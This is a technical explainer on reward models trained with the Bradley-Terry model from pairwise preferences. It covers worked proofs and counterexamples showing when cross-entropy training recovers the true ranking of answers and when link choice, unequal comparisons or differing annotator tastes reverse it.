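# When reward models trained on pairwise preferences recover the right ranking, and how label noise reverses it

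## Reward models trained on pairs of answers

A reward model gives an answer a single number meant to reflect how good the answer is. Developers of large language models use reward models because people cannot read every answer that a language model produces while it learns. A reward model can learn from a limited set of human judgements and then score every answer. Usually, an annotator compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until the preferred answers tend to get the higher scores. This method is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model to produce answers that score well.

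To score answers out of ten, annotators have to apply the same scale to every answer and share that scale with each other. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players from human choices between video clips one to two seconds long. They chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also replaced the people with a program that knew the true reward and supplied either comparisons or exact reward totals. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards varied so much in size that exact totals were hard to fit. On the Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

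A trained reward model can select among finished answers. For example, the language model writes sixteen answers to a prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. A reward model can also guide training. In group-based reinforcement learning, the language model writes several answers to one prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and the training step makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

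All of this assumes that each answer has a true score, an unobserved quality by which the reward model is meant to rank answers. The gap between two answers is the difference between their true scores. A group is a set of answers that can sensibly be compared, usually answers to the same prompt. Search engines likewise compare pages only as results for the same query.

### The link and the loss

Annotators do not always pick the better answer. The link is the function that turns a gap into the probability that they do. Write $r(a)$ for the true score of answer $a$, and $d = r(a) - r(b)$ for the gap between $a$ and $b$. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, describes a broad family of models in which the probability of preferring $a$ is $H(d)$, where $H$ rises from 0 to 1 and satisfies $H(-d) = 1 - H(d)$. A gap of zero then means a coin toss. The Bradley-Terry model is the member of this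 family whose link is the logistic function:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

The better answer has a 73% chance of winning the comparison when the reward gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 98% when it is 4.

Under the logistic link, reward gaps add, so odds multiply. If annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case, so the odds of A over C must be 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, show that the whole model can be derived from this multiplication rule, though real annotators' preferences need not follow it.

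Training replaces the unknown true scores with learned scores $s(a)$ and $s(b)$. Let $m = s(a) - s(b)$, and let $y$ be 1 if the annotator preferred $a$ and 0 if the annotator preferred $b$. The binary cross-entropy loss for the pair is

$$\ell = -\,y \log \sigma(m) - (1 - y) \log\bigl(1 - \sigma(m)\bigr)$$

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the label that the annotator actually chose.

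Suppose the learned scores put $a$ ahead by 2, so that the predicted probability for $a$ is 0.881. If the annotator preferred $a$, the loss is $-\log 0.881 = 0.127$. If the annotator preferred $b$, the loss is $-\log 0.119 = 2.127$, about seventeen times as much. With equal scores, the loss would be 0.693 for either label. However, a label's effect on the scores depends on the slope of the loss, whose size equals the probability that the model gave to the label that did not occur. This is 0.119 for the agreeing label and 0.881 for the contrary one, so at this difference one contrary label offsets 7.4 agreeing labels. If 88% of the labels on this pair favour $a$, the opposing effects cancel and the difference stays at 2. A contrary label has the same effect whether it records a real preference or a mistake.

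The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. If each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, the labels also do not determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another.

### From handwriting samples to language models

The idea dates from 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out to measure qualities that no instrument could measure, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. He assumed that the excellence an observer perceives in a specimen varies between occasions according to a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and he used the proportion of judgements favouring one specimen over another to calculate how far apart they were in excellence. His link is therefore the cumulative normal curve.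 The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed the logistic version at about the same time, for chess tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952.

Bradley came to the subject through taste tests, where tasters can try only a few samples because they tire. In his experience with food and consumer testing, the model usually fitted well. When it failed, one of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which swayed the comparisons involving that product. Both Bradley and Hamilton et al. report that the logistic and normal curves give very similar results in practice.

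These early models estimated one number per product or player. In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) replaced the list of numbers with a neural network, RankNet, which computed a score for each web page from 569 features of the page and the query. They trained it on pairs with the logistic link and the cross-entropy loss given above. Their data covered 17,004 queries with up to 1,000 pages each, and RankNet ranked pages only against other pages for the same query. They pointed out that the loss for a badly misordered pair grows only in proportion to the score difference, which probably makes it more robust to noisy labels than a squared error.

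Christiano and colleagues applied the same loss to reinforcement learning. With 700 human comparisons per task, their simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained directly on the true reward. They also modified the loss to account for label noise. They assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, reasoning that people sometimes make mistakes however large the gap in reward is. Under the plain logistic link, the error rate falls towards zero as the gap grows.

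The formula has hardly changed since. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents Bradley-Terry training as the standard way to build a reward model, and *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses the same link function and loss to fit a separate reward model for each user.

### Annotators who differ and annotators who waver

The link function determines how often annotators prefer the worse answer, but not why. Thurstone distinguished between a single observer who judges the same pair many times, not always consistently, and a group whose members each judge every pair once and disagree with one another. He was willing to use his equation for both, but thought the group version safe only if the judges were not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of the specimens.

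*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes how the Bradley-Terry model for language models can arise from differences between annotators. Each annotator perceives an answer's true score plus a personal bias and always chooses the answer with the higher sum, so the only randomness is in which annotator is drawn from the population. If the difference between the biases for two answers has a standard logistic distribution, the choice probabilities match the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The paper notes that the same formula results if the scores are fixed and the comparison itself is random.

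When each pair has only one label, from an annotator drawn at random, we cannot tell from the data whether annotators waver or have fixed biases. An annotator who wavers will favour the better answer on average if asked often enough, but one with a fixed bias will make the same choice every time, so only more annotators can help.

Pooling judges can hide large disagreements between them, as in an example that Bradley retells from the 1952 paper. Two tasters compared pork roasts from pigs on three diets, judging every pair of diets five times each. For the first taster, diet 1 won one comparison out of ten, while the other two diets tied with seven wins each. For the second taster, diet 1 came first with seven wins. A model fitted to the pooled data put diet 1 last, with eight wins out of twenty. That order contradicts the second taster on two of the three pairs, and calling his choices label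 noise would mean deciding whose taste counts. Thurstone wrote in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that his proportions were proportions of similar judgements, because there was no objective criterion for a correct judgement. Calling a label wrong requires saying what the true score measures, which may be something like factual accuracy or the typical preference of some population.

### One comparison per answer

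The Bradley-Terry model is easy to fit to a chess league because each player plays many games. Sun and colleagues give a modern equivalent, the public chatbot arena, where people vote between the outputs of two language models. The arena had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model, and only 130 numbers had to be estimated from them.

In reward modelling, by contrast, every answer to every prompt is a separate player, and it is usually compared only once. $N$ answers then give $N/2$ comparisons, but the theory that Sun and colleagues cite requires on the order of $N \log N$ to estimate $N$ separate scores.

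If each answer had its own free score, finite estimates would not exist. When two answers are compared once and never with any others, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the winner's score rises, so the best-fitting difference is infinite. In the league version, finite estimates require that, however the players are divided into two groups, each group has beaten the other at least once. A collection of isolated pairs fails that condition and also contains no information about how an answer in one pair ranks against an answer in another.

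A reward model can score an answer that no annotator has seen, because it computes each score from features of the prompt and the answer instead of fitting a separate score for every answer. The features are typically an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model derives from the text. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum, $s(a) = w \cdot x(a)$, where $x(a)$ is the list of features and $w$ the weights. The difference between two scores is then $w \cdot (x(a) - x(b))$, and training amounts to ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Statisticians were using this version by 1973. Neural networks replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function, but all the pairs still share one set of parameters.

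A label on one pair, whether correct or mistaken, shifts the scores of every answer with similar features. The learned order of two answers may therefore depend more on the labels on thousands of other pairs than on the label on the pair itself. If one answer is true and another false but their features are nearly the same, a smooth model will give them nearly the same score however the annotators vote.

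### Probabilities, gaps and order

A reward model can be correct in its probabilities, its score gaps, or its ranking. Its probabilities are correct if, for example, annotators choose an answer 80% of the time when the model predicts 80%. Its gaps are correct if the differences between its scores match the true differences up to a common scale. If annotators follow the logistic link, correct probabilities imply correct gaps, and correct gaps imply a correct ranking. With unlimited labels and a flexible enough model, cross-entropy training then recovers all three. Recovering the correct ranking is known as rank consistency.

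A correct ranking does not guarantee correct preference probabilities. Suppose three answers have true scores of 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model scores them 0, 3 and 3.1. The model ranks them correctly, but it predicts a 52% chance that the top answer is preferred to the middle one, when the true chance is 73%.

A reward model can predict the correct preference probabilities and still get the gaps between scores wrong if it uses the wrong link function. Under a standard normal link, labelers prefer the better answer 84% of the time when the true gap is 1 and 97.7% of the time when it is 2. A logistic model needs score differences of 1.67 and 3.76 to match these figures, so the second gap appears 2.25 times as large as the first instead of twice as large. The model still scores the better answer higher in both pairs.

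A reward model that ranks answers correctly can choose the best of several samples, even if its scores differ from the true ones. In the conference version of *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) require the learned difference in score between any two answers to have the same sign as the true difference. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true score meets this requirement, so the best sample still scores highest. Selecting the best sample requires even less, because errors in ranking the other samples against each other don't affect the choice.

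Sun and colleagues extend the argument to contextual bandits, where a learner makes one choice per situation and receives its reward at once. An ideal learner would always produce the top-scoring answer, whatever the margin. Actual reinforcement learning moves towards that ideal in steps, and the size of the gaps between scores affects those steps. If four answers in a group score 0, 1, 2 and 3, the average is 1.5, so training makes the answer scoring 2 more likely. If the top score were 10 instead of 3, the order would be the same, but the average would be 3.25 and training would make that same answer less likely.

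Developers also commonly penalise the language model for drifting from its starting behaviour. Under the standard form of that penalty, the sizes of the score differences matter even if training reaches the optimum. The optimal model multiplies the starting odds of answer $a$ over answer $b$ by $e^{(s(a)-s(b))/\beta}$, where $s$ is the score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, so doubling every score difference squares that factor. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly but exaggerates the score differences would therefore push the language model much further than the true scores warrant.

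## Proof that cross-entropy training recovers the ranking under a logistic link

This proof shows that cross-entropy training recovers probabilities, gaps and order under the logistic link. Let $r_i$ be the true score of answer $i$ in a group of $n$ answers, and let $s_i$ be its learned score. Annotators prefer $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_{ij} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$. They may not compare every pair, but each pair they do compare receives a share $w_{ij} > 0$ of the labels.

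With unlimited labels, the average loss settles at its expected value:

$$L(s) = \sum_{\text{compared pairs}} w_{ij}\,\bigl[-p_{ij}\log\sigma(s_i - s_j) - (1 - p_{ij})\log\bigl(1-\sigma(s_i - s_j)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The population minimiser is the set of scores that minimises $L$. Suppose the comparisons connect every answer in the group to every other, directly or through a chain of other answers. The theorem is that $s$ minimises $L$ exactly when $s_i - s_j = r_i - r_j$ for every pair in the group, including pairs that nobody compared. The learned order then matches the true order, which is rank consistency.

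### The proof

Start with a single pair. Let $p$ be the true preference probability and $q$ the predicted one. The expected loss is $-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$, and its slope in $q$ is

$$\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is negative while $q$ is below $p$ and positive once $q$ is above it, so the loss has one minimum, at $q = p$. Any other prediction costs extra, by an amount known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

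$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Under the logistic link, one set of scores minimizes the loss on every pair, even though each answer's score is shared by all comparisons involving that answer. Setting $s_i = r_i$ for every answer gives $\sigma(s_i - s_j) = p_{ij}$ on all pairs, which puts each pair's loss at its minimum. No other scores can achieve a lower total loss. Any scores that achieve the same total must also put every compared pair at its minimum, because no pair can go below its minimum to offset an excess elsewhere.

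So any minimiser satisfies $\sigma(s_i - s_j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$ on the compared pairs. Since $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, the gaps themselves must be equal. For a pair that nobody compared, add up the gaps along a chain. If annotators compared 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, then

$$s_1 - s_3 = (s_1 - s_2) + (s_2 - s_3) = (r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) = r_1 - r_3$$

The same addition works for a chain of any length. Equal gaps have equal signs, so the order follows.

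The population minimiser does not depend on the weights $w_{ij}$, even if 98% of the labels are for one pair. This holds only because the loss on every pair can reach its own minimum at the same time.

Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, use the single-pair fact to prove that the scores that best fit the annotators' labels converge to the true scores as the number of annotators grows. The proof assumes that the set of answers is fixed, that each annotator compares pairs at the same relative frequencies, and that a unique finite best fit exists.

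### Three answers, with and without a missing link

Let answers A, B and C have true scores 2, 1 and 0. Annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.731, B to C with probability 0.731, and A to C with probability 0.881. Inverting the logistic function gives back the gaps:

$$\log\frac{0.731}{0.269} = 1.00 \qquad \log\frac{0.881}{0.119} = 2.00$$

The three gaps are consistent, since the gap of 1 between A and B plus the gap of 1 between B and C equals the gap of 2 between A and C. If we set C's score to 0, the learned scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0.

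If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, these scores give an average loss of 0.510. No scores can give a lower loss, because the annotators' choices are partly random. Giving all three answers the same score raises the loss to 0.693, and swapping the scores of A and B instead raises it to 0.714.

If nobody compares A with C, their comparisons with B still determine the gap between A and C, which is 2. But if nobody compares C with either A or B, the expected loss contains only the pair A and B. Minimizing it sets the gap between them at 1, but the loss is the same whether C scores 10, 1.5 or −10, so C could rank first, second or last.

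More labels on A and B would not help. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that, in general, no amount of data can order two items if no comparisons link their parts of the group. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) uses strengths, $e^{s_i}$, in place of scores, and notes that doubling every strength on one side of such a divide leaves the likelihood unchanged. Doubling a strength adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ to the score.

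The comparisons used to train a reward model rarely connect all the answers, but features shared between answers can make up for the missing comparisons. Suppose that the true score is a weighted sum of features, $r = w^* \cdot x$, and that the reward model has the same form, with weights $w$. The argument above then shows that $w \cdot \delta = w^* \cdot \delta$ for the feature difference $\delta$ of every compared pair. If these differences span the feature space, $w$ must equal $w^*$, and the model ranks every answer correctly, including answers that no annotator has seen.

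Shared features can replace connected comparisons only if the true score has the form that the model uses, whereas connected comparisons work for any true scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes a reward model's scores as underdetermined beyond the coverage of its labelled data.

### Annotators who never err

The theorem also requires preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The logistic link guarantees this for finite true scores, but real annotators may agree unanimously on some pairs. If everyone prefers A to B, no finite scores minimise the loss, as also happens when a pair has only one label. Training still scores A above B, but the size of the gap between their scores depends on when training stops.

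The ranking can also be lost when annotators are unanimous. Suppose they always prefer A to B and A to C, and never compare B with C. Training then puts both B and C far below A, but the labels don't determine which of the two is better. If the annotators instead followed the logistic link, with true scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the same two comparisons would be enough to rank all three. Annotators would prefer A to B at odds of 2.7 to 1 and A to C at odds of 7.4 to 1. These error rates show that A scores 1 higher than B and 2 higher than C, so B must score 1 higher than C.

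Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a version of this for sequences of actions. Unlimited comparisons with logistic noise reveal how much better one sequence is than another, whereas noiseless comparisons reveal only which is better. They caution that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise.

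An answer can also win all its comparisons by luck, but this becomes unlikely as labels accumulate. A bound in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) implies that, for the three answers above, 50 labels on each pair give a finite solution with probability at least 98.9%.

### Scorers that cannot fit and training that falls short

The second step of the proof sets every learned score equal to the true one, so the reward model must be able to represent the true scores, at least up to an additive constant. If it can't, training may produce the wrong ranking even with unlimited labels.

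For instance, suppose a scorer multiplies an answer's length by a single learned weight. A has 300 words, B has 400 and C has 100, with true scores of 2, 1 and 0 as before. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the expected loss is smallest at a weight of 0.378 per hundred words, which gives scores of 1.13 for A, 1.51 for B and 0.38 for C. The model ranks B first, although annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time. Any positive weight orders two of the three pairs correctly, and no weight does better. More labels make the estimate of 0.378 more precise but don't correct the ranking.

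Even a scorer that can fit the probabilities must be trained well enough, and the Kullback-Leibler formula gives the margin for error. To rank a pair wrongly or as a tie, a model must give the better answer a probability of 0.5 or less, so its excess loss on that pair is at least the divergence between $p$ and 0.5. This divergence is 0.328 for a gap of 2 and 0.111 for a gap of 1, but only 0.00125 for a gap of 0.1. In the three-answer example, with equally frequent pairs, an average loss within 0.037 of the minimum guarantees the right order. For groups that contain pairs with small gaps, the loss must be much nearer its minimum to guarantee the right order.

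If every answer had its own free score, the loss would be convex, so a minimum would be easy to find. This isn't guaranteed with a neural network. Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that training reaches the global minimum, and their theorem accounts for how far training falls short of it. They show that predicted probabilities approach the true ones as labels accumulate, provided the true score is smooth enough, the network is suitable and the shortfall is small. The learned differences between scores then approach the true differences over a large part of the feature space.

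The bound on the error in a gap includes the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, which becomes large when $p$ is near 0 or 1. An error of 0.01 in the probability changes the gap by 0.04 near $p = 0.5$, but by 0.70 between $p = 0.98$ and $p = 0.99$.

Such errors matter most when the order of two answers is inferred through a chain of comparisons. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example in which B beats C only 2% of the time. If A beats B with probability 0.9999, the logistic link implies that A beats C 99.5% of the time. If a model learns 0.9801 instead of 0.9999, the implied probability drops to 50.1%. An error of two percentage points on A versus B reduces the reward gap between A and C from 5.3 to almost zero, and a slightly larger error would reverse their order.

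### The constant and the unit

The theorem recovers only the differences between scores, so their zero point can be chosen without affecting the ranking. Two common choices are to fix one item's score at zero or to make all the scores sum to zero. Wu and colleagues discuss both and recommend the second because it minimises the total variance of the estimates.

When annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, a different constant can be added to the scores for each prompt without changing the loss. Suppose the answers to one prompt have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the answers to another have true scores of 5 and 4. A reward model that gives the first three answers their true scores but gives the other two 0.5 and −0.5 has the same loss as one that gives all five their true scores. It ranks the answers to each prompt correctly, but it places both answers to the second prompt below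 the best answer to the first.

In a linear scorer, this freedom comes from features that depend only on the prompt. Such a feature has the same value for both answers, so it cancels in the difference and the labels give no information about its weight. Comparing answers to different prompts would remove the freedom. If annotators apply the same link to these comparisons, even one joins two connected groups into a larger one with a single shared constant. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to answers to the same prompt. In practice, annotators may not be able to sensibly judge a poem against a proof.

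The unit of the scores is also open if we don't know how sharply annotators discriminate. Suppose they follow $\sigma(\beta d)$, where $d$ is the gap and $\beta > 0$ measures their sharpness. Sun and colleagues use this form to describe annotator ability, from coin tosses at $\beta = 0$ to perfect labels as $\beta$ goes to infinity. The proof goes through with $\beta r_i$ in place of $r_i$, so the learned scores are

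$$s_i = \beta r_i + c$$

With $\beta = 2$, true scores of 2, 1 and 0 become learned scores of 4, 2 and 0. Annotators with $\beta = 1$ would produce the same label probabilities if the answers' true scores were twice as far apart.

Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant both preserve order, so the ranking within a group is unchanged. Across groups, however, $\beta$ may vary along with $c$. If annotators are sharp about arithmetic ($\beta = 3$) and vague about poetry ($\beta = 0.5$), a true gap of 1 appears as 3 for arithmetic and 0.5 for poetry, so even the sizes of the gaps are not comparable between prompts. In Skalse and colleagues' setting, comparisons determine both the scale and the constant, but only because the sharpness is known and annotators can compare a sequence with an empty one, whose value is zero.

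The constant that pairwise training leaves undetermined for each prompt can still be useful in practice. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested six reward models on 378 prompts with four human-rated answers each. It pooled all the answers and kept the 30% with the highest scores. The kept answers had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random selection. *Poolwise* then subtracted from each score the model's average score on twelve other answers to the same prompt. This changed no ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the kept answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

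The three of the six models that had learned from pairwise preferences lost 0.15 to 0.33 points. Their raw scores therefore contained information about differences between prompts that the Bradley-Terry loss had not required them to learn. This is probably because features such as factual accuracy vary both within and between prompts, so weights learned from one kind of difference also apply to the other.

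Ranking answers well within prompts did not guarantee selecting helpful answers across prompts. In a separate experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models on ratings, with and without a term that matched each prompt's average score to its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained without the term ordered slightly more pairs correctly within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers it selected across prompts were 0.118 points less helpful.

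### The rank-consistency proposition in HUMOR

*From Perception to Punchline* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to memes. Its system, HUMOR, writes meme captions, and its reward model learns from pairs of memes to predict which is funnier. The researchers group memes by template, usually a shared base image, because they doubt that people can compare humour reliably across templates. Each meme $i$ has a true score $r_i$ between 0 and 1, and annotators prefer meme $i$ to meme $j$ with probability $\Lambda(r_i - r_j)$, where the link $\Lambda$ is strictly increasing. The reward model itself uses the logistic link and the cross-entropy loss.

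Their proposition is that for any strictly increasing link, minimising this loss recovers the true order within the group. They make three assumptions:

- The data consist of independent pairs drawn from within the group, with "non-degenerate coverage".
- The scorer is rich enough to fit the best possible decision boundary.
- The scores are identifiable up to a constant for each group.

The proof requires coverage to mean at least that the comparisons connect the group. The second assumption is weaker than what the proof uses, because a decision boundary only separates the pairs in which $i$ is more likely to win from those in which $j$ is, while the proof requires the scorer to match every preference probability exactly.

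The proof sets $\sigma(s_i - s_j) = \Lambda(r_i - r_j)$ for each pair and inverts the logistic function. This makes the learned gap $s_i - s_j$ a strictly increasing function of the true gap $r_i - r_j$, so the two have the same sign. By the theorem above, the result holds if $\Lambda$ is logistic with any fixed sharpness. Without a sharpness parameter, true scores between 0 and 1 would cap every preference probability at 73%.

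For other links, the learned gaps that match the preference probabilities may not sum consistently. Suppose three items have true scores spaced 1 apart. Under the standard normal link, matching the probabilities requires learned gaps of 1.67 between neighbors and 3.76 between the first and last items, as worked out earlier, but two gaps of 1.67 sum to only 3.34. No scores can then minimize the loss on all three pairs at once, so the first line of Li and colleagues' proof fails. The learned scores might still rank the items correctly, but showing that requires a different argument, which the next section covers.

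## Proofs and counterexamples when the logistic assumptions fail

The rank-consistency proof by Li and colleagues needs learned gaps that add up along a chain of answers, and few links provide them. Let $\psi(d)$ be the log-odds of the preference probability at a true gap of $d$, which is the learned gap that fits such a pair exactly. If two neighbouring gaps are $d_1$ and $d_2$, one set of scores can fit all three pairs only if

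$$\psi(d_1 + d_2) = \psi(d_1) + \psi(d_2)$$

The only increasing functions that satisfy this for all gaps are straight lines through zero, $\psi(d) = \beta d$. These correspond to the logistic link with sharpness $\beta$, so the proof covers only the logistic link.

Under the normal link, with true scores of 2, 1 and 0, a logistic model cannot match all three preference probabilities exactly. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the expected loss is smallest at scores of 3.46, 1.73 and 0. The model then predicts 84.9% for each neighbouring pair, where the true figure is 84.1%, and 96.9% for the outer pair, where it is 97.7%. All three probabilities are slightly wrong, but the order is right. A different proof shows that the correct order is not a coincidence.

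### Win totals decide the order when comparisons are equal

Suppose annotators compare every pair in a group of $n$ answers equally often and prefer $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$. Up to a constant factor, the slope of the expected loss in the score $s_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = \sum_{j \neq i} \bigl[\sigma(s_i - s_j) - p_{ij}\bigr]$$

At the minimum this slope is zero for every answer, so the model's predicted win total for each answer equals the actual total, $W_i = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$. This total is also called the answer's Borda score, after a voting rule. Individual predictions can be wrong, as long as the errors for each answer sum to zero.

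Now add an imaginary comparison of answer $i$ with itself, which it wins with probability $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$. The condition becomes

$$F(s_i) = W_i + \tfrac12, \qquad F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sigma(x - s_j)$$

Because $F$ is strictly increasing and the same for every answer, one answer has a higher learned score than another exactly when it has a larger win total.

The same step connects win totals to true scores. If $p_{ij} = H(r_i - r_j)$ for a strictly increasing link with $H(0) = \tfrac12$, then

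$$W_i + \tfrac12 = G(r_i), \qquad G(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} H(x - r_j)$$

and $G$ is strictly increasing too. Learned scores and true scores both rise with the win total, so they put the answers in the same order. In the example above, the win totals are 1.82, 1.00 and 0.18.

So Li and colleagues' conclusion is true for any such link when all pairs in the group are equally frequent. The requirement that $H(-d) = 1 - H(d)$ is mild, because one of the two answers has to win. It can fail if annotators favour whichever answer they see first, but showing every pair in both orders equally often restores it. The link can have flat stretches, as long as it never falls and the better answer always wins more than half the time. For example, a link that levels off at 95% because annotators sometimes click the wrong button still gives the right order.

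Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the first half of this result, that learned scores rank answers by their win totals, for any preference probabilities. They also allow a penalty on the squared scores, which keeps the scores finite when annotators are unanimous. The penalty adds $\lambda s_i$ to the left-hand side of the condition, which still increases with $s_i$. They also prove a theorem for annotators who perceive each answer's value with random noise. If the noise has the same distribution for every answer, as with the normal noise in Thurstone's model, the learned order matches the order of average values.

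In the reinforcement learning stage of HUMOR, Li and colleagues also rank memes by win totals, summing the reward model's predicted win probabilities for each meme. If each sum includes all of a meme's pairs, this preserves the model's ranking, since the predicted total is $F(s_i) - \tfrac12$. When pairs are missing, they divide the sum by the number of opponents, so a meme compared only with weak opponents may rank too high.

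### Unequal comparisons can reverse the order

If pair $i, j$ receives a share $w_{ij}$ of the labels, the condition at the minimum is

$$\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\bigl[\sigma(s_i - s_j) - p_{ij}\bigr] = 0$$

Each answer now has its own weights, so no single function $F$ applies to the whole group and the proof fails. The weights didn't affect the ranking under the logistic link, because the scores could fit every pair at once, but under other links the ranking depends on which pairs are chosen.

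In one example, annotators who follow the standard normal link compare four answers: A, B, C and a middling answer M. They compare B directly with C. They compare A only with M, and they also compare M with C.

| Answer | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.10 | 3.52 |
| B | 2.00 | 3.76 |
| M | 1.05 | 1.76 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The three comparisons don't form a loop, so the model can fit each one exactly. B beats C with probability 0.977, which gives a learned gap of 3.76. A beats M with probability 0.853, and M beats C with the same probability. Each of these gaps is 1.76, which puts A 3.52 above C. The model therefore scores B above A and predicts that annotators would prefer A only 44% of the time, when the true figure is 54%. More labels on these three pairs would not correct the error.

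This example satisfies Li and colleagues' assumptions. The comparisons connect the group, the scorer can give any answer any score, and the true scores fall between 0 and 1, as HUMOR requires, once they are divided by 2.1 and the link is rescaled to compensate. The model can still fail with some labels on every pair, which "non-degenerate coverage" can be read as requiring. If annotators compare each of the other three pairs 5% as often as the original ones, B still comes out ahead, though at 7% the model gets the order right.

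The reversal happens because log-odds under the normal link grow faster than the gap. One comparison across a wide gap therefore yields a larger learned difference than several comparisons that cover the same distance in steps. This can misrank answers even when one is clearly better. If B is 3 above C and annotators compare the two directly, the learned gap is 6.61. Very small steps give a learned gap of only 1.60 per unit of true gap. An answer connected to C by such steps must be more than 4.1 above C to outrank B, so it could be a full point better than B and still rank lower. Annotators who compared that answer directly with B would choose it at least 84% of the time. If the link instead flattens at large gaps, answers at the end of a chain of small steps score too high.

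The win-total proof doesn't apply to HUMOR's training pairs, because they are not equally frequent. Li and colleagues build the pairs in five tiers of difficulty, from memes with unrelated text to memes that their own fine-tuned model wrote, and give the harder tiers more weight. Whether this reverses any pairs depends on the annotators' link function.

### Annotators with different tastes

We have assumed so far that every annotator judges by the same true scores. If annotators value different things, one could define an answer's true score as its average value to them. A reward model trained on their comparisons does not always rank answers by that average, even if every pair is compared equally often.

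Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers, A, B and C. Sixty percent of annotators value A at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value B at 3, and the other 10% value it at 1. Everyone values C at 2. The average values are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C. Each annotator always picks the answer they value more, so A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A has the highest average value and also wins a majority against each of the other two.

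But the win totals are 1.2 for A, 1.3 for B and 0.5 for C, so the reward model ranks B first. Its scores are about 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C, and it predicts that 54% of annotators prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. B ranks first because of its wide margin over C. Without C, A would come first. A reward model's ranking of two answers may therefore depend on what else the annotators saw. Duplicated answers can have the same effect, since each copy of C would add to B's lead. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) mentions one repair, a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss by Procaccia and colleagues that makes the result robust to such duplicates.

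Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's win total, suitably scaled, is its average percentile in the annotators' individual rankings. A percentile records how many answers an annotator likes less, but not how much less. In their example, a chatbot advises school students about college. Most users come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but a few users need the grant badly. Mentioning it is worth more on average than omitting it, yet a reward model trained on the users' comparisons learns to give the higher score to the answer that omits it.

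In one of the paper's simulations, answers are numbers between 0 and 1. Every annotator values an answer below 0.8 at its own number. Half the annotators value a higher answer at twice its number, and the other half value it at zero. Every answer's average value therefore equals its number, but an answer at 0.9 has the same win total as one at 0.4, because half the annotators rank the 0.9 answer at the bottom. The scores the paper's model learned closely followed the win totals rather than the averages.

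No training method can recover the averages from comparisons alone. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to every annotator, while B is worth 3 to half of them and −1 to the other half. B is then better on average. If B is instead worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the second, it is worse on average. The same half of the annotators choose B in both cases, so the labels are identical and any method must get at least one case wrong. Ratings would distinguish the cases if the annotators' scales were comparable.

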